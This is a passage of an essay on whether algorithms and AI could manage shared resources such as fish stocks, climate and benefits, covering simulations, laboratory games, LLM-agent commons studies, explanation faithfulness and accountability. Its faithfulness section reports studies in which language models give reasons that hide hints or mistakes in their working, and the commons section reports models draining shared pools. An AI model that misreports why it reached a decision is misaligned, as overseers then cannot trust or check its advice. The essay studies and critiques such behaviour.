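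*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation that divides the world into 27 fictional regions, each run by a program designed to make its own region better off. Every five simulated years, each program decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to charge. The researchers can add a round of bargaining before these decisions, in which one region might offer to cut its emissions by 30% if another cuts by 20%, and the other accepts or refuses. In their trials, programs that could bargain cut emissions more than programs that could not.

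Once a region in the RICE-N simulation has accepted a deal, the simulation removes every choice that would break it. A region that has promised to cut by 20% can't choose 10%, even if cheating would benefit it. RICE-N therefore compares negotiating procedures on the assumption that everyone keeps their word, and it can't show whether they would. Real negotiations often end before anyone makes a promise. Dekarbo update reports that the UN climate conference in Antalya collapsed in November 2026 after the EU, Britain and several island states rejected a text that didn't mention fossil fuels.

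Even a simulation with realistic cheating would be weak evidence for letting a program set emissions. Fisheries scientists can compare a simulated stock with surveys every year and correct the model, but nobody has observed an economy under three degrees of warming, so a climate model's estimate of the harm is largely an educated guess. As with the simulated epidemics, a program can also score well by exploiting an error in the model, for example by relying on renewable energy that the model underprices.

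### A thermostat for the planet

Research on solar geoengineering offers the clearest example of how an algorithm might control the climate. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Someone would have to decide each year how much to release, and in many simulations a controller that works on the same principle as a thermostat makes that decision.

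A typical controller starts from a planned amount and adds two corrections. One depends on how far the temperature is from the target now, and the other on the sum of all the gaps so far. Suppose the plan is 8 million tonnes a year, and the controller adds 5 million tonnes for each degree of the current gap and 3 million for each degree of the accumulated gap:

| Year | Degrees above target | Accumulated gap | Release (million tonnes) |
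|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 9.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 8 + 0 + 0.9 = 8.9 |

In the third year the temperature is on target, but the release stays 0.9 million tonnes above the plan. The plan was evidently too low, and the second correction makes up for it without anyone having to find out why.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2014) tested how well yearly corrections to solar geoengineering handle uncertainty about the climate's response in *Explicit Feedback and the Management of Uncertainty in Meeting Climate Objectives with Solar Geoengineering*. They designed the strategy on one climate model and then applied it to a second, which stood in for the real world. With yearly corrections, the strategy met its target in both models. A schedule fixed in advance did much worse, particularly when the designers had misjudged how strongly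 the planet would respond. This is better evidence than success in a single model, although two climate models can share a mistake.

Later controllers handle several targets at once. *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project* (Tilmes, Richter and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations in which a controller chose how much sulphur dioxide to release at each of four latitudes. It kept three measures near their 2020 levels for the rest of the century while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising: the average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. By the end of the century it was releasing around 50 million tonnes a year, roughly three times what Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption put into the atmosphere.

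A controller can adjust sunlight this way because the droplets cool the planet within months and fall out within a year or two, so it can soon correct a release that was too large. A similar controller for emissions would keep tightening its measures before the earlier ones had time to work, as the lockdown program does, but with a delay of decades instead of two weeks. The sunlight controller would also need no cooperation from drivers or power station operators. One country with enough aircraft could carry out its instructions. This removes the free-rider problem but lets that country cool everyone else's climate without their consent.

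Governments would also find such a machine hard to overrule. If emissions had kept rising for fifty years while the droplets hid the warming, switching it off would bring back most of that warming within a decade or two, much faster than farms or forests could adapt. An emergency switch would therefore not be a safe way to take back control from an algorithm that had gone wrong. People would have to lower the releases over many years, and they would need some procedure for deciding how much to release each year.

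## Whether people cooperate when a machine decides

Catch limits, emissions targets and lockdowns depend on people's restraint, although a machine that managed the planet's sunlight would not need it from drivers or fishing fleets. Governments don't always show that restraint, even after accepting a formula's result. The blue whiting parties accepted the total catch set by a formula and then overshot it every year. In laboratory games, groups have looked after a shared resource much better when a trained program divided it among them, but that program had a power over the players that nobody has over states.

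### A field of two hundred flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had a program manage an imaginary field of flowers for groups of four people playing online. The field starts with 200 flowers, the most it can hold. Each round, the program divides flowers among the players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. Every flower they return grows into 1.4. The game ends after 40 rounds, or sooner if the field is empty. The players don't know about the 40-round limit.

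Suppose each of the four players receives 50 flowers. If everyone keeps 14 and returns 36, the 144 returned flowers grow to just over 200 and the field is full again. Each player can earn 560 flowers this way over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything, each earns 50 and the game ends. But a player who keeps one more flower shrinks the next field by only 1.4 flowers, and if the program always divides the field equally, his next share falls by just a quarter of that, or about a third of a flower. The other three players bear the rest of the loss.

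The researchers tested three simple rules, with 40 groups each. The equal rule gave every player the same amount, however little they had returned, and only 5% of the groups still had a field at the end. The proportional rule divided the field according to each player's share of the last round's returns. A player who returned nothing received nothing, so they had nothing to return and stayed out for good. These games lasted to the end 60% of the time, but never with all four players, and often with only one. The third rule, a mixture of the other two, kept all four players going in 30% of games.

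To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs far more practice games than people could play. They therefore recorded 537 games between people and used them to train neural networks to predict how many flowers a person would return, given the latest offers, the last round's returns and the size of the field. The program that divides the field, which the researchers call the planner, then practiced with these networks in place of people. It was trained to maximize the total number of flowers that players kept over the whole game.

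The planner then managed the field for 40 new groups of real people. They earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best-earning of the three simple rules. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means that everyone earns the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The planner kept 65% of games going to the end, more than half of them with all four players.

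The virtual players had predicted these results closely. Their accuracy matters because a planner trained on a bad imitation of people could have learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes, as programs trained on faulty epidemic or climate models may do. Nobody can check a simulated climate within an hour, as Koster and colleagues could check their simulator against new groups of people.

The planner shared the flowers fairly equally when the field was full, and gave more to the players who replenished it when the field was low. If a player returned nothing, the planner usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer, which gave them a chance to recover.

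### The planner's rule in one line

The planner's rule was hidden in a neural network, so Koster and colleagues wrote a formula that behaves similarly. It divides one part of the field equally and the rest in proportion to the last round's returns. If the field holds *R* flowers, the equal part is (*R* ÷ 200)²² of the total. The exponent of 22 came from trying many values on the virtual players. It makes the formula strict until the field is almost full:

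| Flowers in the field | Part divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

With 150 flowers in the field, a free rider gets almost nothing and the other players rebuild the stock. Once the stock is full, the free rider gets a quarter of it and can take part again. In simulations, letting players back earlier didn't work because their offers were too small.

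In a second experiment, groups under the formula earned about as much as groups under the planner, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on the additional games and compared the two systems again, with 80 groups under each. This time, groups under the planner earned more than groups under the formula, but their earnings were less equal.

Players still preferred the formula, rating it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. They were also more willing to play under it again. The comparison somewhat favored the formula, because the researchers explained to one set of players how it worked but told the other set only that the planner was meant to earn everyone as much as possible.

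Another experiment tested whether people would cooperate if they knew the right level of restraint. The researchers told groups under the proportional rule that the field could last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, and that a player who kept more might earn more than the others. Knowing the right level did not secure compliance. Over three successive games, these groups' earnings fell, while earnings under the planner rose.

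All the rules in these experiments had the same power over the field, yet earnings differed widely, which shows that central control isn't enough without a good rule. But the good rule can be written in one line, and a committee could apply it with a calculator. Koster and colleagues say machine learning could help by informing policymakers rather than replacing them.

The players came only from the United Kingdom and the United States, and each group shared a single field. Real users often share several resources with different neighbours, as Norway shares some fish stocks with the EU and others with Russia. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) put a similar planner in charge of many overlapping pools. In one kind of network, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, while under equal sharing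 it fell to almost zero. They too could replace the planner with a simpler rule, which kept poorly connected players from running out of resources and the best-connected ones from accumulating too much. But their players were simulated and copied more successful neighbours by a fixed formula, so the study is weak evidence of how people would behave.

### Agents that contribute for people

People can also delegate only the decision of how much they themselves will contribute. Researchers in Brussels studied this with the collective-risk dilemma, a game used as a simple model of climate action. Each member of a group starts with some money, and the group has ten rounds to put enough of it into a common pot. If the pot falls short, the members will probably lose whatever they have kept.

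In the version of the game used in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six people each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The target was 120, so the group could meet it if everyone gave 2 every round. If they missed it, they had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left. Of the 12 groups that played for themselves, 8 reached the target. In another 23 groups, each person chose one of five simple agents or set up their own, and the agent then played every round. Of these groups, 20 reached the target.

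Delegation may have helped by committing people to a plan. Someone who sees another player contribute nothing in the fourth round may stop contributing out of anger, but he can't do this if his agent is already playing. The numbers are small, however, and two more successes among the 12 groups without agents would have nearly closed the gap.

The benefit also didn't appear when three people played alongside three agents taken from successful groups. Of these 16 mixed groups, 11 reached the target. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

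A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% chance of losing everything if the group missed it. This lower risk made cooperation harder to justify. If everyone contributes a fair share, each person keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each has a 50% chance of keeping 40, which is worth the same on average.

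In two of the experiment's four conditions, people could contribute 0, 2 or 4. Groups with agents contributed more than groups without them in these conditions, but were not detectably more likely to reach the target. In the other two conditions, people could also contribute 1 or 3, and 91% of groups without agents reached the target, compared with only about half of groups with agents.

The agents' owners mostly wanted to reach the target. Their groups' contributions were often close to it on average, but varied too much from group to group. If the target is 80 and one group contributes 90 and another 70, the average meets the target, but the first group has wasted 10 units and the second may lose everything.

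People playing for themselves could correct such errors near the end. Suppose the pot holds 74 units before the last round. Four people can see that they need 6 more, and they succeed if each gives 2. The agents could be set to respond to the others' last contributions and the total in the pot, but not to the number of rounds left. If all four were set to give 1 with 74 units in the pot, the group would finish with 78, which is 2 short of the target.

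Terrucha and colleagues also had every group play an unexpected second game, before which people could reprogram their agents. After failing in the first game, people with agents increased their contributions in the second. Among groups without agents, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Delegation may therefore make people more forgiving, perhaps because they see a shortfall as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal. But this comparison is weak because only seven groups without agents had failed.

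Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, said in an announcement by VUB, one of his two universities in Brussels, that the agents struggled with unexpected circumstances and last-minute decisions. He warned that it was "a dangerous illusion" to hand everything over to technology without staying involved.

His warning is partly about the tables of settings these agents followed. A language model of late 2026 could easily count the rounds and notice that 6 units were missing. But an agent that can respond to anything can also respond to a free rider by stopping its own contributions, and then its owner loses the commitment that made delegation useful. The exceptions clause in a fisheries rule involves the same compromise between flexibility and commitment.

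### When language models do the fishing

If people let language models fish, trade or buy electricity for them, the models become users of the shared resource. GovSim, a simulation introduced in 2024, tests how well they preserve it. In its fishing version, several copies of a model fish the same lake. Each privately decides how much to catch, the remaining fish multiply up to the number the lake can hold, and the copies talk before the next round. The game ends early if too few fish are left. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource.

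Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models than these 2024 ones (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) and found that they could sustain a shared energy reserve only when there was enough for everyone. In each run, four copies of one model had to keep their own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate. When their needs exceeded the most that the reserve could renew, they took too much and left themselves with less power later. In the scarcest setting, their requests in the early rounds averaged 1.21 times the most that the reserve could renew.

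This was poor planning as well as selfishness. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its current value. A model that planned further ahead might therefore do better even if it gave no weight to other users' outcomes.

Groups may also do better with a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. Before each round of fishing, four candidates with different personalities propose rules for the group, and the members vote. The winner's proposal guides everyone's catch but isn't binding. Across 640 runs with three older models, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders and caught 55% more in total.

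Some of the gain may have come from the candidates rather than the elections. In every elected group, between one and three of the candidates had instructions to value the group's catch, while the leaderless groups had no such members. The researchers also tried appointing one leader for the whole game. These are the averages for groups of eight using GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful:

| Leader | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Total catch |
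|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected each round | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, values the group's catch | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections, and a bad one did worse than no leader. Elections protected against the worst result but fell short of the best, which is a reasonable tradeoff for anyone who can't be sure beforehand what kind of leader they will get. Bostrom's singleton presents the same choice on a larger scale.

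The leaders in that simulation could only propose rules. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one member more power over the resource itself. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same $30 limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains.

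When power was equal, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. On average, the share of runs that lasted to the end fell by 53% with a boss, 77% with a king, and 87% with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. Each model played each version only five times, and the results varied. GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five runs with a king, and GPT-5 in none.

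Many of the kings also lowered their own scores. A player earned one point for every $3 taken, plus a quarter point for every dollar the group left in the pool. If the other three players take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 points plus 15 for the $60 left, and the pool refills, so he can earn 20 points in each of the 12 rounds. As with the energy reserve, better planning might have prevented much of the damage.

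Like these kings, Koster's planner could leave players with nothing. It used that power to sustain the field because its objective was to maximize the players' total earnings and it kept nothing for itself. A machine that controlled a real resource would need a similar objective, and people would have to be confident that nobody could change it.

Without central control, large groups had the most trouble cooperating. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three recent language models to write strategies for several games, some meant to serve the group and others to serve the user alone. They then simulated 512 people who each used one of these strategies and tended to copy people who earned more. In a common-pool resource game, groups of four scored 91% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Groups of 64 scored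 15%, and most of their members used selfish strategies.

Willis and colleagues suggest that in small groups, cooperative users sometimes meet only each other, so they do very well and others copy them. If half of the population is cooperative, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing no selfish user. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion. The blue whiting agreement has five parties and the UN climate talks have nearly two hundred, so giving every government a capable negotiating agent might help manage blue whiting but do little about climate change. However, Willis's agents were anonymous and couldn't talk, whereas governments know who broke an agreement and can complain.

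None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, so the failure rates they report may already be out of date. A better model would probably avoid draining a reserve it depends on. It would still face a conflict of interest whenever its user would really gain at everyone else's expense, and a model that served its user perfectly would take that gain.

### From four players to sovereign states

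Koster's planner could only decide who received flowers next. It never forced anyone to return one, but controlling the supply was enough because players had no other way to get flowers. Governments, however, get their fish by sending boats to sea, so a state that dislikes its share can set its own quota or leave the agreement.

Suppose five countries let the planner's formula divide a catch limit of 1 million tonnes. One of them has overfished, so the formula gives it nothing and divides the whole limit among the other four. In the laboratory, the excluded player would earn nothing and the stock would recover, but at sea the excluded country sets its own quota of 300,000 tonnes and catches it, bringing the total to 1.3 million. The punishment has made the overfishing worse because the formula had already reallocated the excluded country's share to the other four.

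Other countries could close their ports to the offender's boats or refuse to buy its fish. But a port that turns boats away loses business, and each country would rather its neighbours took that loss. Enforcing the limit therefore becomes another collective-action problem. A program could detect the overfishing and calculate a fair penalty, but governments would still have to impose it.

The experiment applies better where one authority already controls access to the resource. A national government can withhold next year's quota from a boat owner who cheats, and its coastguard can stop him from fishing without one. The EU has similar control over the power stations in its carbon market, because they can't leave it without closing or moving. But the experiment was a simple game with small sums at stake. Koster and colleagues suggest trying such systems first where mistakes would do little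 harm, such as managing queues at an amusement park.

The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each take too much. A machine might well help prevent it where somebody already controls the resource but divides it by a bad rule. To divide a resource between states, a machine would first need control over who gets what, and governments that can't agree on shares of blue whiting are unlikely to grant it. A short formula could use that control almost as well as a neural network, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't remove the main obstacle.

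States might still copy parts of the planner's rule in a treaty. They could agree to suspend an overfishing country for a short, fixed period, and to offer it a worthwhile share once the stock recovers. A useful next experiment would let players pick flowers without the planner's permission, and let the others pay to stop them. If groups still cooperated, that would be much better evidence of how states would behave than a game in which the planner holds every flower.

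## Whether the decision can be explained, and who answers for it

People who played the flower game preferred the one-line formula to the neural network. The researchers had explained only the formula to them. A fisher whose quota has just fallen by 60% has much more at stake. When she asks the ministry to explain, she may want to know how the algorithm arrived at the number, why that number should serve the government's stated aim, or why she should accept it when it means losing her boat. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

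### Three questions about one number

Under the harvest rule with thresholds at 40,000 and 80,000 tonnes, a stock of 60,000 tonnes gives a catch of 6,000 tonnes. This decision can be explained almost completely, since the fisher can redo the sum on her phone. She would have more trouble checking the figure of 60,000, which comes from a separate statistical model. To find out why the lower threshold is 40,000 tonnes and not 30,000, she needs the reports on the simulations in which scientists tried different thresholds.

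Neither the rule nor the simulations give her a reason to accept the cut. She might accept it because her association helped choose the rule, or because crews in the next port lost the same share. Those reasons are about how people have treated one another, and they would be just as good or bad if a neural network had produced the number.

Nobody can read a trained network the way they would read a formula, and this matters more when the network has many inputs. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes a program whose only input is the size of a fish stock and whose only output is a quota. An official could run such a program on 200 stock sizes and plot the results as a curve, and a fisher would learn as much from the curve as from a formula. With ten inputs, and twenty values to try for each,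 there would be about 10 trillion combinations. Chapman and colleagues' complaint that people can't tell what drives a trained program's choices is therefore much stronger for a program with ten inputs than for one with a single input. John Danaher bases an argument about legitimacy on this opacity.

Scientists can test a network in the same simulations as a formula, so the network can do equally well on the second question. But they can see from the formula that the catch is zero below 40,000 tonnes, whereas they have to run the network to find out what it does at 15,000 tonnes.

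A language model can answer all three questions in fluent sentences and then take follow-up questions. A scientist can check its answer to the second, such as a claim that a catch of 6,000 tonnes will let the stock grow, without knowing how the model chose the number. Its answer to the first is harder to check. Suppose the model writes that it chose 6,000 tonnes because surveys found few young fish, when it followed a remark in the request that the minister had 6,000 in mind. Its next recommendation will then depend on the minister's next remark, and nobody reading the explanation will know. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what produced the answer.

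### Whether language models give their real reasons

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful, and averaged 53.9% when the hint was the user's own opinion.

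By a count of keywords, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A ministry that published only the final answer would therefore usually leave out the hint that influenced it. The exact rates are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Even a model's written working can be wrong about how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that added 36 and 59 partly by using remembered patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave the school method of carrying digits from column to column. Barez and colleagues accept that on hard problems a model may need its written steps to reach the answer at all, and that the steps are then more likely to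 be the real ones. The written steps are therefore more likely to be trustworthy for a long stock calculation than for the choice between 6,000 and 7,000 tonnes when the calculation supports either, and a minister's remark could have the most effect on that choice.

A different test gives a better result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. They had a model judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would conclude about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. They measured the improvement as a share of the most it could have been:

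gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain would be 0.07 ÷ 0.25, or 28%. Across the 18 models tested, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack.

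However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and its explanation was that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An official could test a model's advice on fishing quotas the same way. If it recommends a cut for Iceland because Iceland overfished, she can swap the names of Iceland and Norway without changing the catch figures, and see whether the recommendation changes. She should repeat the test, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and reasons to the same question.

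Researchers have also studied models' internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes planting representations of ideas in models and asking the models about their internal states. The models sometimes reported them correctly but usually failed. A recent tool instead translates a model's internal states into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that the tool's training rewards a description if a second network can reconstruct the internal state from it, so a description can pass by identifying the state correctly while being wrong about what the state does. They prefer to alter the state and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts, but this takes a lot of work for each question.

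### Whether people do

People also give wrong reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their judgements and name plausible ones instead.

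They also admitted that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that people can know their decision process without knowing what caused it. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the stockings and liked the last pair best, without knowing why she liked it. This distinction is only partly reassuring for public decisions, because the public wants to know both how a minister weighed the larger quota and what made him favour it.

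Newer experiments suggest that people can explain their choices better than earlier work indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then compared this with what the person reported. The average correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films it was 0.57. Many people had considered only one feature of the homes, which is easy to report, but the match was still close when these people were excluded. People were also more accurate about their own choices than observers who had seen every choice, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

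Setting a catch limit is more like choosing between homes than judging identical stockings, because a minister also weighs several known considerations. But the home-hunters had nothing to hide, whereas a minister may know that he raised the limit to please a marginal constituency and say that he did it for the stock. The Faroese side defended the 2026 mackerel total by saying that it followed the scientists' principle, and an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason for the decision or a justification found later.

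Supporters of machine authority argue that a machine could explain its decisions, and some expect it to do this better than politicians. A published formula shows how its number was calculated, but a neural network on its own gives no reasons. A language model can give more reasons than any politician, on demand, but none of these studies compared how honest those reasons are with how honest a politician's are.

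Barez and colleagues argue that people should hold AI to a higher standard anyway, for three reasons. Lawyers can check a person's account against documents, developers can train a model in ways that teach it to hide its aims, and inspecting a model is acceptable, whereas nobody has the right to search a person's brain. The second is a reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but the third means that a model can be easier to investigate than a minister even if it is worse at giving its reasons. An official can remove the minister's remark from the request and run the model again, which is impossible with a cabinet meeting. This helps the public only if outsiders can get access to the same version of the model and the exact request, and a ministry or a company may refuse both.

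### Who answers if the stock collapses

Chapman and colleagues ask who is responsible if people follow a trained program's quotas and the fish stock collapses. They expect the question to be hard to settle in law. If fishers sued the company that built the program, they would have to show that the collapse was a foreseeable result of the company's negligence. But the behavior of a program trained by reinforcement learning depends on the conditions it meets and the rewards it receives, so the company could blame those. A court might then decide that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Companies that expected to escape liability this way would have less reason to prevent a collapse and more freedom to build programs that served their own interests.

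This argument is strongest for a program that keeps learning while it is in use. If a government freezes the program after training, the company can check beforehand what quota it gives for a stock of 15,000 tonnes, and failing to check would be ordinary carelessness. The collapse would also be hard to call unforeseeable, since everyone in the business knows that overfishing can destroy a stock, even if nobody could have said which year's quota would do it. Chapman and colleagues describe a risk but cite no court decision on such a program, and when they wrote, most environmental uses of reinforcement learning were still proposals.

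Chapman and colleagues worry about private companies' influence regardless of who wins in court. Companies already hold much of the satellite data that governments use to monitor forests and land. If they also supply the program, they can shape which policies ministers consider, even when ministers make the final choice. Their example is a program that recommends carbon taxes and subsidies, because companies have an obvious interest in which options it includes. Chapman and colleagues recommend open software and published records of how developers trained and adjusted each program, because training is often too expensive for outsiders to repeat.

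Whoever builds the simulated world also has power over the result, because they decide what the program can observe, what it can do and what it gets rewarded for. If it observes only the number of cod, it can't respond to a shortage of the small fish that cod eat. If it can only set a yearly tonnage, it will never propose closing the spawning grounds for six weeks, even if that would work well. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people already define environmental problems to suit themselves, without any machine learning. In one respect, a program could make this easier to trace, because its permitted actions are listed in the code, and a citizen who can read the list can ask who left closures off it.

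### The responsibility gap

The general problem is older than current AI. In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can fairly hold someone responsible only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. If an ordinary machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the building's owner didn't choose those settings either. If neither had enough control, Matthias's argument leaves no one to hold responsible. He thought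 society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with this gap.

Several philosophers disagree. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that too many people are responsible rather than too few. If a fish stock collapsed, for example, they might include the developers, the scientists who built the simulator, the officials who approved the program and the ministers who adopted it. Champagne describes two other replies. Daniel Tigard denies that the responsibility gap exists, and Peter Königs accepts that it does but doesn't think it is a problem.

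Kiener's reply fits fisheries well. Even if ministers couldn't predict a particular quota, they could control whether to adopt the program, and they can answer for adopting one they knew they couldn't predict. Matthias himself allows that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. But if several people are responsible and each blames the others, a fishing town may be no better off than if no one were responsible.

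The town mainly needs someone who has to explain the failure, pay for it and correct the program. A law can assign those duties in advance without settling who deserves blame, just as an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. Matthias notes that society sometimes uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A compensation fund would help the crews, but it wouldn't make anyone fix the program.

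### Blaming whoever was nearest

The person at the controls is often the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, and its designers had given the operators misleading information.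 Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating them as its main cause when other people had shaped what they could see and do.

A fisheries official could end up in the same position if she had two days every December to approve 40 catch limits proposed by a program. Suppose she has no survey data of her own and would have to justify any change to a minister who paid a lot for the program. If one stock collapses, her signature will be on the limit. People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, so her approval may not have made the limits safer. A government that wants her to be a real check on the program has to give her independent data, enough time and the power to refuse. Otherwise, the minister who set up the arrangement should answer for it.

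### Two benefit scandals

Inquiries into two failures of automated government traced responsibility to people. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, describe both in an opinion piece against handing public services to AI. They write that a self-learning system in the Netherlands helped to wrongly accuse about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and more than 2,000 children went into state care.

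Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame the system's design. A Dutch parliamentary committee spread the blame much more widely in its December 2020 report. It found that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised the legislators who wrote harsh rules and the courts that upheld them. Parents who made a small mistake could lose a whole year's benefit. A fairer program would have accused different people, but under the same harsh rules. The government resigned in January 2021.

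Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts between 2015 and 2019, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. Its method was easy to explain. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits. The government then told her to repay the benefits unless she could prove she had earned nothing in those fortnights.

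Robodebt's calculations could therefore be fully explained, but the system still failed the other two tests. The averages didn't show what people owed, and the people who received the demands had no good reason to accept them. By contrast, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that nobody, including its creators, could fully explain a program that Arkansas used to allocate home care. Both systems hurt people, so publishing a formula isn't enough protection.

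An Australian royal commission reported on Robodebt in 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It questioned ministers and officials in public, and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging incomes this way didn't fit the law. In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The responsibility gap was no obstacle, because people had made the important decisions about the program and left a record of them. But the records came out years after the first demands, and only because a commission could compel people to produce them.

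A similar inquiry into a failed catch limit could find out who had approved the program, but would have more trouble showing that the limit caused the damage. A court can tell from a student's payslips whether she owed money in a given fortnight, but no document shows how many cod there would have been under a lower limit. The stock might have collapsed because the water warmed, or because boats ignored the limit. The harm may also take ten years to appear, after the ministers have retired. And a benefit demand goes to a named person who can appeal, whereas a quota affects thousands of people, including some who have not yet started fishing.

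It is also harder to hold anyone accountable for international limits, because the parties have no shared parliament that could order an inquiry. When governments disagreed about how to count the bluefin caught by American anglers, nobody in the tuna commission had the authority to settle even this question of counting.

### What the EU's AI Act would require

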